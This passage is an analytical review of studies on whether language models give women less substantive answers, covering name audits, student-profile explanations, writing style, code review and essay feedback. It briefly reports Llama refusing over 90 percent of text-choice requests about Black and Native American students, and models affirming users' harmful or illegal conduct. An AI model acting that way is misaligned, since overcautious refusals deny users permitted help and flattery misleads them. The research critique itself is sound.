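Harmful stereotypes were rare in every model, with a net rate below 0.1 percent of pairs on random requests. Requests for stories produced the highest rates, above 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the newer models stayed below 1 percent in every task. Chance alone doesn't explain these small rates, because it would have produced equal numbers of pairs that fitted a stereotype and pairs that reversed it, and across tasks in GPT-4o-mini the pairs that fitted one were about ten times as common.

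An answer can be stereotyped without being less substantive. In one of the published examples, a user asked what "RRSO" is. When the user was named Stephanie, the answer defined it as risk-reducing salpingo-oophorectomy, the removal of the ovaries and fallopian tubes, and explained who has the operation and why. When the user was named Robert, the answer listed three possible meanings, including "Regional Radiation Safety Officer", and requested more context. GPT-4o's assessment and most of the human raters' scores indicated a harmful stereotype. Stephanie still got the fuller explanation, at least if she was asking about the operation.

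### Simpler language and fewer technical terms

Eloundou and colleagues also looked for small differences in how the answers were written. GPT-4o first examined a few requests at a time, each with two answers, and suggested features that differed between the answers. It then compared a much larger set of pairs on each feature, without labels showing which name each answer had gone to.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o-mini. Each percentage is how often GPT-4o picked the answer given to a user with a name from that group as the one with the feature, so 50 percent means no difference.

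| Task | Feature | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | Uses simpler language | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| All requests | Includes more specific examples | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Provide information and links | Gives simplified explanations | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Provide information and links | Uses specific terminology | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Provide information and links | Is more detailed | 48.1% | 51.9% |
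| Provide company information | Includes more industry jargon | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Review legal document | Uses simpler language | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Debug code | Uses simpler language | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Debug code | Is more technical | 49.1% | 50.9% |

The differences are all in the same direction, with simpler answers for women and more specific ones for men, but they are very small. A split of 52.1 to 47.9 means that in 10,000 comparisons, GPT-4o picks the woman's answer as the simplified one about 420 more times than the man's. Debugging, the most technical of these tasks, has some of the smallest gaps.

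GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge are unlikely to have created these differences. It wasn't told which answer belonged to which name, so a mistake was as likely to favour one group as the other. Something in the answers must have varied with the name, but GPT-4o could have described that difference wrongly. If answers to women were a little chattier, for instance, it might have described them as simpler even when they contained the same facts.

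People often disagreed with GPT-4o about these features. Fifty people rated each pair of answers, with roughly 50 pairs for each feature. GPT-4o and the average person leaned the same way in 76 percent of pairs for technical terms and 90 percent for gender stereotypes, but only 58 percent for simple language, which is little better than guessing. Eloundou and colleagues point out that agreement means less when two answers are nearly equal. But the correlations, which don't have that problem, were also weaker for simple language and technical terms than for stereotypes.

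In one example, a user said that a concert in May 1943 had been delayed until "today" and asked for the date 40 days earlier. One answer worked it out in steps from the 1943 date, while the other ignored that date and counted back from August 2024. GPT-4o was almost certain that the answer with the steps used simpler language, but most people thought the opposite. GPT-4o also chose as simpler the reply that explained the rule in the example about "I are to finish this". If it often counts a spelled-out explanation as simple, some of the "simplified" answers to women may have explained more than the answers to men did. The researchers picked both examples because the disagreement was large, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

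Ratings of technical terminology may also reflect how detailed an answer is. For a question about who is president of Taiwan, one answer named Lai Ching-te and gave his party and the date he took office. The other named his predecessor, who had already left office. GPT-4o and the human raters both strongly favoured the first as having more technical terminology, although both answers had almost none. They seem to have been responding to detail, so the figures for terminology shouldn't be taken literally. The ratings are still relevant here, since specifics are part of a substantive explanation.

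The published task-specific features cover ten of the 66 tasks, ranging from debugging code to recommending restaurants. They don't include explaining a mathematical concept, solving a physics problem or explaining a medical condition, which are much closer to the question about current and voltage. The random sample of all requests can include these tasks, but it mixes them with jokes, emails and travel plans. Scientific explanations could therefore have a larger gap than the sample's average, or no gap.

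In a separate test, Eloundou and colleagues stated the user's gender instead of implying it. They compared answers for a user whose profile read "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." with answers for one whose profile mentioned only Canada. Across 12 tasks, stating that the user was a woman produced more stereotyping than any of six other descriptions (three religions, two disabilities and being non-binary). The rates were still lower than in the comparison of women's and men's names.

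This may not conflict with the finding by Weeber and colleagues that explicit statements change answers more than names do, because the two comparisons in OpenAI's audit have different baselines. The researchers compared a woman with a man when they tested names, but with someone of unstated gender when they tested profiles. If a model treats a user of unknown gender as somewhere between the two, the gap for profiles will be smaller even if the cue is just as strong. The researchers also gave the judge different instructions for the profiles, and they measured only stereotypes, so the test doesn't show whether the stated gender made explanations simpler.

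### When the model is told to adapt to the student

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) told models that they were teaching, for example, a "female" student about a subject, and asked them to provide an explanation suited to "the student's experience and prior knowledge". The prompt gave no information about either, so a model that followed the instruction could only guess from the description. The ChatGPT audit, by contrast, did not ask the model to use the names.

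The researchers tested nine models but did most of the work on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 27 descriptions in six sets: sex or gender, race, religion, disability, income and national origin. In one task, the model chose among ready-made texts of different difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own explanation of one of 207 subjects, and the researchers calculated its grade level.

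To compare the six sets, they standardized the results. If $F(s)$ is the average difficulty for students with description $s$, the score is

$$Z(s) = \frac{F(s) - \text{mean of } F \text{ in the set}}{\text{standard deviation of } F \text{ in the set}}.$$

Sex or gender and race had the lowest average absolute values of $Z$ and the smallest gaps between the highest and lowest $Z$. Income had the highest average absolute value, and income and disability had the largest gaps.

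It is hard to tell from these rankings whether a student would notice the difference. As written, the formula divides by the differences it is meant to measure, so if a set had two descriptions, average grade levels of 10.0 and 10.1 would give the same pair of scores as 8 and 12. The low values for gender are consistent with a small effect, but they don't give its size in grade levels.

The direction of the effect depended on the model. When choosing among news articles, GPT-4o picked easier ones for female students than for male students, while Gemini and Llama tended to pick harder ones for female students. When writing their own explanations, Gemini and Llama again used more complex language for female students, while GPT-4o's results were mixed.

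The news articles were a poor test of technical detail because they came from a site for people learning English, where the easier versions were written for readers with less English rather than less knowledge. Weissburg and colleagues also included descriptions whose correct order is known, such as "beginner" and "expert", and many models chose easier texts for experts than expected. To justify its choice, GPT-4o wrote that advanced students are best suited to "high-level" explanations, so it may have treated a short overview as high-level.

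Grade level worked better as a measure when the models wrote their own explanations, which averaged roughly grade 7 for a child, 10 for a teenager, 13 for a college student and 20 for an expert. It therefore captured large differences in how the models adapted explanations to their audience, even though it can fail to detect that a mechanism has been deleted.

The content of some explanations also changed. In a lesson on exchange rates, GPT-4o gave a low-income student an example about trading apples for oranges, while its explanation for a high-income student was written for someone interested in international business or investment. A student's income is no evidence of whether they need the fruit example, though it could be a good way to start, since an exchange rate is the price of swapping one thing for another.

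### Gender beside income and disability

Gupta and colleagues built 100 profiles of Indian students and 100 of American students, each combining gender with income, disability, location, type of college and either caste or race. The Indian profiles also included the language the student had been taught in. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B) then chose or wrote explanations of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, with the same instruction to suit the student's experience and prior knowledge.

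After correction for the number of comparisons, gender had no significant effect in most conditions. Income had significant effects in every model and in both countries, with effect sizes from 0.21 to 0.81. Disabled students usually got simpler explanations, though GPT-OSS 20B gave them more complex ones in some tests. The contrast is clear in GPT-4o-mini's explanations of problems from India's engineering entrance exam, written for the Indian profiles:

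| Students compared | Average grade levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 10.93 and 10.94 | 0.01 |
| High and low income | 11.11 and 10.68 | 0.43 |
| Able-bodied and disabled | 11.13 and 10.63 | 0.50 |

Explanations for women and men showed no detectable difference in grade level, and the estimate is fairly precise. The profiles included 33 women and 41 men, each with 50 explanations. The effect size for income suggests that individual explanations had a standard deviation of about two grade levels. If all the explanations were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gender difference would be about ±0.13 grade levels around the measured value. The real interval is somewhat wider because explanations for the same profile or problem resemble each other, but a gender gap as large as the income gap would still have been easy to detect.

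Where gender did matter, it mainly affected non-binary students. GPT-4o-mini's explanations for them averaged 10.73 in the same test, significantly below the average for women. Across the 16 combinations of model, country and problem set in which models wrote explanations, non-binary students were furthest from the average in 14, men in two and women in none. But when GPT-4o chose among ready-made solutions for American students, women were furthest from the average, with solutions 0.10 to 0.16 levels easier on a five-level scale. GPT-4o had also chosen easier texts for female students in the study by Weissburg and colleagues, so it may have a small but real tendency to choose easier material for women.

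A long profile could hide an effect of gender, since the model can also respond to details such as the student's income and college. Gupta and colleagues partly checked this by varying one characteristic at a time and keeping the others neutral. They found consistent gaps for income, college, disability, language of instruction and location, but did not list gender among them. Gender might still matter in combination with other characteristics. When they used a statistical method to divide the variation in GPT-4o-mini's grade levels among the characteristics, being male ranked sixth in importance, even though men and women differed little on average.

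One published example resembles the question about current and voltage. A lamp and a capacitor are connected in series to a 200-volt supply, with 100 volts across the lamp, and the student has to find the phase angle between the current and the supply voltage. Qwen explained the problem to two invented Indian students, both men. Its explanation scored a grade level of 18.66 for a high-income student at an elite engineering institute and 8.42 for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area at a state college.

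The simpler explanation gave more background, including what a capacitor does and what a phase angle is, which the more complex one assumed the student knew. But it reached its length limit before giving the angle, so the student never got the answer. The more complex one gave the correct angle of 60 degrees. Both explanations wrongly subtracted the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get the voltage across the capacitor. The two voltages peak at different times, so the correct figure is about 173 volts. The difference of ten grade levels does not measure how much background an explanation gives, whether it reaches the answer, or whether its steps are correct.

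The small gender gaps in these two studies are more informative because the models were instructed to adapt to what they had been told about the student, and they did so with income and disability. If they had also strongly associated being a woman with knowing less mathematics, the reading level would probably have differed more by gender.

On the other hand, an explicit description may make a model more cautious. In the study by Weissburg and colleagues, models sometimes objected to basing an explanation on the student's characteristics, then chose one anyway. Llama refused to choose a text for more than 90 percent of requests about Black and Native American students. Post-training could plausibly make a model more careful with the word "female" than with a name like Jennifer. A small effect of stated gender is therefore weak evidence about the effect of names, and OpenAI's much larger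 audit remains the better test of that effect.

### Averages and individual questions

Prabhune and colleagues studied real questions and found no clear average gap between women and men. But the amount of information differed significantly on 1 to 38 percent of individual questions, depending on the model and the topic. Chance alone would produce significant differences on about 5 percent of questions, which is more than the lowest rates but well below the highest.

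The two results are compatible if women got more information on some questions and men got more on others, because these gaps would cancel out in the average. An audit that reports only the average would miss them, even with a million requests.

Some of the differences may come from the wording of the gender cue, since a phrase such as "for a woman" can change a question's meaning. That explanation would be much less convincing for a question about a capacitor. To find out whether similar differences appear in technical explanations, researchers would need to ask each question many times with a stored name, then test for differences on each question as well as on average.

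## Technical detail when the user writes in a style more common among women

The way a user writes can noticeably change a model's answers, though the user's name barely changes them. In the main experiment on this, Van Koevering and Field found that four models gave plainer and less formal replies to requests with hedges, tag questions and "we". GPT-4's replies were plainer even when a request in that style was signed with a man's name. The replies were emails and letters, so they don't show whether the same style leads to less substantive explanations.

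### Plainer emails and letters

The requests came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once in a women-associated style and once in a direct style that used short assertive sentences, few hedges and "I" instead of "we". Van Koevering and Field sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model, and compared each pair of replies.

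For emails and job applications, replies to the women-associated style were generally easier to read, used shorter words and had a lower reading grade level. They were also less formal, on a measure that rises with the share of nouns and falls with the share of verbs. GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 on this measure for the women-associated style and 63.1 for the direct one. Politeness and expressions of confidence didn't differ detectably. The resignation letters showed little sign of a difference, but 27 pairs are too few to rule one out.

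Van Koevering and Field write in their abstract that the replies were also shorter. But word count differed significantly in only one of the twelve combinations of model and document (GPT-4's emails), and it didn't differ significantly when they repeated the experiment with names.

For that repeat, they added an instruction to sign off with one of the ten most common women's or men's names in the 1990 US census. The table gives the average grade level of GPT-4's replies.

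| Document | Women-associated style, woman's name | Women-associated style, man's name | Direct style, woman's name | Direct style, man's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 9.56 | 9.60 | 9.93 | 9.92 |
| Job application | 13.35 | 13.21 | 13.72 | 13.73 |
| Resignation letter | 11.09 | 10.85 | 11.58 | 11.33 |

Changing the style moved the grade level by about 0.35 in emails and 0.45 in job applications, while changing the name moved it by less than 0.1 in both. Since the experiment detected the effect of style, it would probably have detected an equally large effect of names. The style effects are close to the 0.43 gap between high-income and low-income students that Gupta and colleagues measured in GPT-4o-mini's explanations.

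A plainer letter isn't necessarily worse. To see how the letters might come across, Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters and choose the more competent author. Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026) quotes Van Koevering as saying that the AI chose the output for the direct style "most of the time". That is true only if ties are left out. GPT-4 called most of the 103 valid comparisons a tie (67), chose the direct-style letter in 25 and chose the other in 11. The results were similar when it chose the smarter author. Leaving out ties, chance would rarely produce splits that uneven.

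### What else the rewriting changed

The comparison is fair only if both versions ask for the same thing. Three people rated 60 rewritten requests against the originals, and for 57 of them a majority judged that the underlying task was the same. But only 98 of the 180 individual ratings were "identical", and some of the published examples differ in ways that could affect the comparison.

One user wanted help with an email to a professor about a homework grade. In the women-associated version, the user asks the model to "guide me on how to write" the email, so the model could reasonably give advice instead of a finished email. Another example begins "Let's compose an email together". GPT-4 responded by offering to help and suggesting that they start with a basic structure, whereas it wrote the email immediately for the direct version. If the measurements include an opening like this, it will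 lower the reply's formality and grade level even if the email itself is just as good.

The rewriting may also have introduced a more explicit gender cue. GPT-4's instructions for the women-associated style included using more pronouns, such as "she" and "her". One original request was for a cover letter for a sailing instructor of unstated gender. The women-associated version refers to "her passion for the water and sailing", while the direct version doesn't mention gender. If the model wrote different letters for the two versions, the reason could be the word "her" rather than the hedges.

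People also rated the women-associated versions as less realistic, giving them an average of 3.35 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.33 for the direct versions and 4.37 for real requests. So the experiment compared a natural style with a somewhat exaggerated one, and the effect might be much smaller for a real user who writes "maybe" once.

Other ways of signalling a user's identity also change how hard a request is to read. Tonneau and colleagues found that translating questions into African American English lowered their reading grade level by 0.65, while stating the user's identity explicitly raised it by 1.63.

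### Whether the models were echoing the request

To test whether GPT-4 was only mirroring the style of the requests, Van Koevering and Field measured how well each feature of a request predicted the same feature of the reply. The requests explained at most 34 percent of the variation in the replies, for the number of different words in job applications, and at most 7.4 percent for grade level. In Human Resources Director's article, Van Koevering says mirroring accounts for "a third or less".

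These percentages are shares of the variation among all the replies, most of which comes from differences between tasks. Echoing could account for a much higher share of the gap between the two styles. If the grade levels of job applications had a standard deviation of 2, for example, a gap of 0.45 between two equally large groups would account for only about 1.3 percent of the variation. Echoing that explains 7.4 percent could then be large enough to produce the whole gap.

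The two versions of a request differed by about 15 points in formality, and GPT-4's emails differed by 2.9. GPT-4 would have produced the gap between the emails by copying only about a fifth of the difference between the requests.

Two other results suggest that GPT-4 wasn't simply copying the user's wording. The women-associated requests had 7 to 60 times the density of polite wording, but the replies were about equally polite. Some hedges and expressive adjectives did carry over into the replies, but a statistical test indicated that they accounted for only part of the difference in complexity, and only on a few measures. These results rule out the explanation that the model just repeated the user's words, but it may still have answered casual requests more casually.

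### Inside a small Llama model

Van Koevering and Field also examined the activations of Llama 3.2 3B to see how it represents style and gender. Their linear probes distinguished the two styles with up to 0.988 accuracy, and women's names from men's with up to 0.717, where guessing would give 0.50. Both probes were most accurate at the fifth of the model's 28 layers.

The high accuracy for style is unsurprising, since GPT-4 had filled one set of requests with hedges and removed them from the other. A probe that separates the two sets shows that the model's activations encode the wording, but not that the model infers the user's gender from it. The lower accuracy for names may be partly because the researchers averaged the activations over the whole request, which dilutes the signal from a single name.

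The paper is inconsistent about how style and gender are related. Its abstract says that the model encodes names "in the same representational space" as style, and that this suggests a shared mechanism. Its results section describes the two as "largely orthogonal", meaning that the model can represent one independently of the other. If the second description is right, it counts against the idea that the model treats hedges as a sign that the user is a woman.

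To find out whether the model uses what it registers, the researchers turned to activation patching, which replaces part of the model's computation and measures the effect on its output. For each of 1,034 pairs of requests, the procedure had four steps:

1. Run the model on the women-associated version and record the probability of each possible next word.
2. Run it on the direct version and save the activations at one layer.
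3. Run the women-associated version again, but replace that layer's activations with the saved ones and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how much the probabilities have changed.

The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $Q(w)$ is the original probability of the word $w$ and $P(w)$ is its probability after the replacement, then

$$D = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

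The measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The average was about 6.4 to 6.6 in the earliest layers, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. Van Koevering and Field conclude that style affects the output mainly through the early layers.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the replacement transfers everything about the direct request, including its content and exact wording. At layer 0, where the model has only converted the words into numbers, the replacement is almost the same as giving the model the direct request. Any two differently worded requests would probably produce a large divergence. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers would also need to swap activations between two requests that are worded differently but in the same style, and they report no such comparison. The measure also covers only the next word,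 so it doesn't show that the replacement made the reply more complex.

A more direct test would start with a probe trained on users who stated their gender, like the ones Neplenbroek and colleagues built. If that probe returned "female" more often for hedged requests, the model would seem to be inferring gender from style. Researchers could then alter the model's internal gender signal and see whether the replies became less plain.

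### Requests for facts and code

*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) tests how well a model explains something more directly than emails do. It simulated 18,000 conversations about recipes, with one model playing a cook and another an assistant. The cook asked about the task, the history of a dish or the science, such as how cutting into a duck's skin affects the way the fat melts. Some cooks were terse ("next"), and others thanked the assistant and made indirect requests. Another model counted the separate pieces of useful information in the replies.

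Politer users got more information. In tests of three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, the most polite cooks received 59 to 75 percent more words per recipe step and 13 to 32 percent more pieces of information than the terse ones, depending on the model. Their replies were also more padded. The difference in information may be partly because the polite cooks were also more curious and asked more questions, while the terse ones often just moved on. Politeness is only one part of the style associated with women, but the result goes against the idea that indirect, friendly requests generally get less substance.

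Informality may matter too. New Scientist (2025) describes research at Amazon in which less formal language made a chatbot's responses less accurate. People in that research were less polite and less grammatical with chatbots than with other people, which is quite different from using hedges and words like "lovely".

Substance is easier to measure in programming, because code either works or doesn't. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026) was a three-part pilot that first compared real coding requests from 13 women and 15 men. The women used more personal pronouns and more hedges such as "can you". But when the researchers ran 34 of the requests through seven models, they found no difference in code quality by the user's gender or by how direct the request was.

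In the second part, 59 people used a model of their choice to solve two programming tasks. Of the women's 39 submissions, 38.5 percent passed all the tests, compared with 43.1 percent of the men's 58. That difference could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in complexity and style. But with so few submissions, the study could have missed a real gap of 10 or 20 percentage points.

Eleven models then reviewed all the code, approving women's submissions in 70.6 percent of reviews and men's in 62.9 percent. Janzen and colleagues call this a bias in favour of women. But their instructions included only the code, not its author's gender, so the models must have been responding to something in the code. The statistical test also treated 1,067 reviews of the same 97 submissions as independent. If the eleven reviewers had always agreed, the 7.7-point gap would have had a margin of error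 of about 19 points. They didn't always agree, so the true margin is smaller, but the gap may still be due to chance.

The third part used artificial requests for five small programs. The code worked about equally often in every style, with 54 to 57 percent passing. Requests in the "female" style produced longer code that scored higher for maintainability. This was at least partly because those requests explicitly asked for comments and used words such as "well-documented" and "maintainable", while the "male" ones used words such as "streamlined" and "optimized".

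### How much of this falls on women

If a model responds differently to different writing styles, this creates a gap between women and men only to the extent that they write differently. In *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?*, Leaper and Robnett (2011) pooled 29 studies with 3,502 participants and found that women used more tentative language than men, but the difference was small (effect size 0.23).

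The difference also depends on the setting and the feature. UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* describes Nicholas Palomares' experiment, in which women and men were equally tentative in emails on neutral topics, such as recommending a restaurant. Taylor's *Hedging but no "Feminine" Adjectives* reports that women in business-themed TED talks used more tag questions than men, but not more of the adjectives that linguists once considered feminine. Janzen and colleagues trained a program to guess gender from coding requests, and it was right on 62 percent of new requests, compared with 58 percent for always guessing "man."

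These figures make it possible to estimate the gap between women and men. If a share $p_w$ of women and $p_m$ of men write in a way that triggers the plainer replies, then

$$\text{gap between women and men} = (p_w - p_m) \times \text{gap between styles}.$$

If a fifth of men write in this style, about 27 percent of women would, assuming an effect size of 0.23 and bell-shaped distributions. The gap of 0.45 grade levels between styles in job applications would then produce an average gap of about 0.03 between women and men. An audit of ordinary users could easily miss that, even though each person who writes in this style would get the full effect.

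A man who writes this way seems to get much the same reply as a woman. When the request had a man's name on it, the style associated with women lowered the grade level of job applications by 0.52, compared with 0.37 when it had a woman's name, a difference that could be due to chance. If hedges affected GPT-4's replies only by suggesting that the user was a woman, a man's name should have weakened their effect. Having the user state "I am a man" would be a stronger test. Van Koevering and Field note that their results apply to anyone who uses these features, and Dobson (2026), in *When 'I think' costs you*, draws the same conclusion from the result for names.

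On this evidence, the models respond to writing style rather than gender. This can still disadvantage women if the style more common among them gets replies that leave out something the user needed, and the disadvantage grows with the gap between how many women and men write that way. A friendlier email may be what the user wanted. But "Could you maybe help us understand why the current leads the voltage?" and "Explain why the current leads the voltage" call for the same explanation. An answer to the first that left out the charge on the capacitor would fail the user, whether a woman or a man had asked. None of these experiments rewrote technical questions in both styles and checked the answers for missing steps.

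## Encouragement, warmth and criticism

When a user asks a model to check their work, criticism is usually the most substantive part of the answer, but praise can displace it. Suppose a student writes, "The current leads because electricity flows faster than voltage." A model could reply, "Voltage doesn't flow, so it can't be slower than the current. It rises late because the capacitor has to charge first." Or it could reply, "I love how confidently you explain this! You have a feel for circuits, and your enthusiasm makes it fun to read." Both replies are 21 words long, but only the first corrects the mistake. The second is an example of feedback withholding, like the inflated feedback some managers give women.

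Chatbots rarely have to stop at a fixed length, so a model can add a compliment without dropping a correction, as it might have to if a reply had room for only four comments. Extra praise for girls is therefore weak evidence that they got less criticism, and researchers have to count the criticisms to find out.

In some situations, models avoid criticizing users of any gender. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which models giving advice on personal conflicts often affirmed what users had done, even when it was harmful or illegal. A gender gap would exist only if models withheld criticism from women more than from men.

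### Feedback on identical essays

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested whether models change their feedback on an essay when given the writer's gender. The study used 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. The feedback came from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

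The researchers told each model to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on particular passages in whatever way would "best address the student's needs". They then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student is female" or "The student is male." Other versions gave the student's race, achievement or motivation, or said that the student had a learning disability or was still learning English. The requests formed counterfactual pairs, but an instruction to address the student's needs encourages a model to use any information about the student, as in the study by Weissburg and colleagues.

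To compare the feedback, Tan and colleagues looked for words that appeared more often for one group. Let $a$ be the number of times a word appears in feedback to girls, out of $A$ words in total, and let $b$ and $B$ be the same figures for boys. Leaving out an adjustment that steadies the estimates for rare words, the method calculates

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{A-a} - \log\frac{b}{B-b}, \qquad z \approx \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1/a + 1/b}}.$$

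If "love" appeared 60 times in 100,000 words addressed to girls and 30 times in 100,000 words addressed to boys, $\delta$ would be 0.69 and $z$ about 3.1. The researchers kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual cutoffs for significance at the 5 percent level. They then listed the 20 strongest words for each group, using only words significant in more than one model.

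Feedback to girls was more affectionate and personal. The words "love", "wonderful", "appreciate", "empathy", "I" and "we" were more common in feedback to girls, and "specific", "why", "explain", "example", "support", "detail" and "data" were more common in feedback to boys. Llama 3.1 8B wrote to a girl, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" GPT-4o wrote to a boy, "Try providing additional evidence or examples from the article to support this claim." GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested that one student describe how community service benefits "girls like us". The researchers chose these comments to illustrate the word lists, so they don't show how the same model responded to a girl and a boy about the same passage.

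The difference was small. When the prompt didn't describe the student, the 20 words typical of feedback to girls made up 6.08 percent of the words counted, which excluded common function words and words about the essay topic. Describing the student as female raised this share by 0.58 percentage points, and describing the student as male lowered it by 0.35. The gap was therefore about 0.93 points, or one extra word in every 108. The reported standard errors imply an effect size of roughly 0.3. "Female" had the smallest effect of the eight descriptions for which the researchers made this calculation. Describing a student as unmotivated raised the share of words typical of feedback to unmotivated students by 4.26 points, and the equivalent increase for English learners was 3.83 points.

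Even the small gap for gender may be an overestimate. The researchers picked the 20 words because they differed in this feedback, then measured the gap in the same feedback, so chance differences that put a word on the list also inflated the gap. The lists also depended on the essay topic. For gender and race, only 24 to 38 percent of the top words were the same for both topics, compared with 63 to 72 percent for learning needs and motivation, although many of the other words were near-synonyms.

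### How much criticism girls lost

Tan and colleagues conclude that girls received less constructive criticism and more praise than boys. But they counted words, not criticisms or compliments, so the study can't show whether girls received less criticism.

The word lists only partly support the conclusion. The praise words "good" and "interesting" were more typical of feedback to boys. The word most typical of feedback to girls was "consider", which usually introduces a suggestion and was also the most typical word for students described as high-achieving or motivated. The most typical word for boys was "try", which was also typical of feedback to students described as low-achieving, unmotivated or learning-disabled. Six of the 20 words typical of feedback to boys were also typical of feedback to unmotivated students, compared with four of the 20 for girls. These overlaps make it harder to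 argue that the models treated boys as the more capable writers.

There is better evidence that the subject of the criticism changed. Feedback to boys more often included words about evidence and reasons, while feedback to girls more often included words about tone, respect and empathy. Tone matters in a letter to a principal, so advice about it can be substantive. But a girl whose argument about Mars lacks evidence needs to be told that, and advice to write with empathy won't help her find any. Scoring the feedback against a checklist of each essay's main weaknesses would measure how much useful criticism girls missed.

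More warmth might also improve the feedback if the corrections stay. According to The Hechinger Report, Tan described the feedback models gave when the prompt didn't describe the student as rather discouraging and focused on corrections. The same article argues that praise can motivate students but can't replace specific, direct criticism.

The researchers also gave the models only a name, such as Emily, Juan or Lakisha. The effects were smaller and less consistent than with explicit descriptions, as in other studies of names. Sparks (2026) points out in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* that the study didn't include the newest models available when she was writing.

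### Changing "he" to "she"

Du and colleagues also studied feedback on 600 student essays, using six models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller DeepSeek model based on Qwen. They used embeddings to measure how much the feedback differed in meaning.

In the first experiment, they used a list of 192 word pairs, such as "he" and "she", to change male words to female ones in 300 essays and female words to male ones in the other 300. Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models, with effect sizes between 0.26 and 0.29. The reverse change had no detectable effect on any model, with effect sizes between −0.03 and 0.03.

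The researchers interpret this as gender bias, but the words they changed often described people in the essays, not the students who wrote them. In one essay, for example, a woman who is late for work fixes her hair in a driverless car. Changing her into a man gives little indication of the writer's gender.

The changes could also affect the feedback simply because the model repeats words from the essay, even if it makes no assumption about the student. Some of the essays were about the Seagoing Cowboys, and the swap changed the name to "Seagoing Cowgirls". In one published excerpt, GPT-4o mini praises the student's passion for the "Seagoing Cowgirls". This repetition might also explain why only one direction had an effect, since the two directions used different essays. If more of the Cowboys essays were in the first set, its feedback would have changed more.

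The second experiment kept the essays unchanged and described the student in the prompt. The student was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school, with matching pronouns. Only three models responded differently depending on the description. The table gives the effect sizes for the distance between each pair of descriptions.

| Model | John and Emily | John and Alex | Emily and Alex |
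|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.19 | 0.92 | 1.06 |

Every effect size was 0.00 for Gemini and the two DeepSeek models. This is evidence that the description didn't shift the feedback as a whole. It is weaker evidence that girls and boys got the same corrections, because leaving out one correction may barely change an embedding.

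The effects for the other three models look large, especially for Llama, but gender may not fully explain them. If gender were the main cause, we would expect feedback to Alex to fall between feedback to John and feedback to Emily, and so to be clearly closer to each than those two were to each other. Instead, the three were almost equally far apart. The models may have been reacting to the particular name or type of school. Feedback that greets the student by name would also differ simply because the names differ.

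The distance between two pieces of feedback doesn't show which is better, so Du and colleagues also examined the wording of 50 samples per group from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. The samples came from feedback that differed clearly between groups, so differences in ordinary feedback are probably smaller. GPT-4o mini used 0.16 first-person pronouns per 100 words with Emily and 0.08 with John, a difference of only one "I" or "my" in about 1,250 words. Academic vocabulary made up 5.1 percent of its words to Emily and 5.4 percent to John.

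Llama's use of "you" and "your" rose from 8.5 to 15.8 per 100 words when male words in the essay were replaced with female ones. In the published excerpts, Llama's feedback on one original essay refers to "the student", while its feedback on the changed version addresses the student directly. The model may have been writing for a teacher in one case and for the student in the other, which would make "you" more frequent without making the feedback less critical.

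The researchers also report that feedback to girls was more directive. GPT-4o mini told Emily, "Avoid overly complex sentences", while its advice to John included more phrases such as "you could". But the rates of wording that gives students a choice differed little, at 28.0 instances per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. Direct instructions can also be useful criticism, and if girls got more of that kind, it would be evidence against feedback withholding.

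The two essay studies disagree about directness. In Tan and colleagues' study, girls got more tentative words, such as "consider" and "may". Both studies found a more personal and enthusiastic tone for girls, so the evidence for a difference in warmth is stronger. LLYC's *Illusion of Equality* (2026), a consultancy's report on 9,600 answers from five models, also describes the tone as more like a friend's with girls and more like a coach's with boys.

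The difference in warmth almost disappears when the only cue is a stored name. In OpenAI's audit, Eloundou and colleagues found that when users asked for information and links, GPT-4o rated the answer given to the user with a woman's name as warmer and more conversational in 50.9 percent of comparisons. For restaurant recommendations, the answer given to the user with a woman's name had more emotive expressions in 52.5 percent.

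### Whether women respond differently to tone

A warmer tone for women would be easier to defend if women learned more from it than men did. Nova (2024), in *Mansplainable AI*, tested how people react to a chatbot's manner, though not how much they learn. In this master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, 108 people each gave a chatbot three ambiguous sentences. The chatbot rated how positive each sentence was, from 1 to 10, and explained its rating. Nova assigned each person at random to one of three versions, all built on an OpenAI model:

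- **Condescending:** the instructions told the model to explain as if to a five-year-old, show no doubt and use phrases such as "It's quite simple".
- **Default:** the instructions let the model explain its rating in any way it saw fit.
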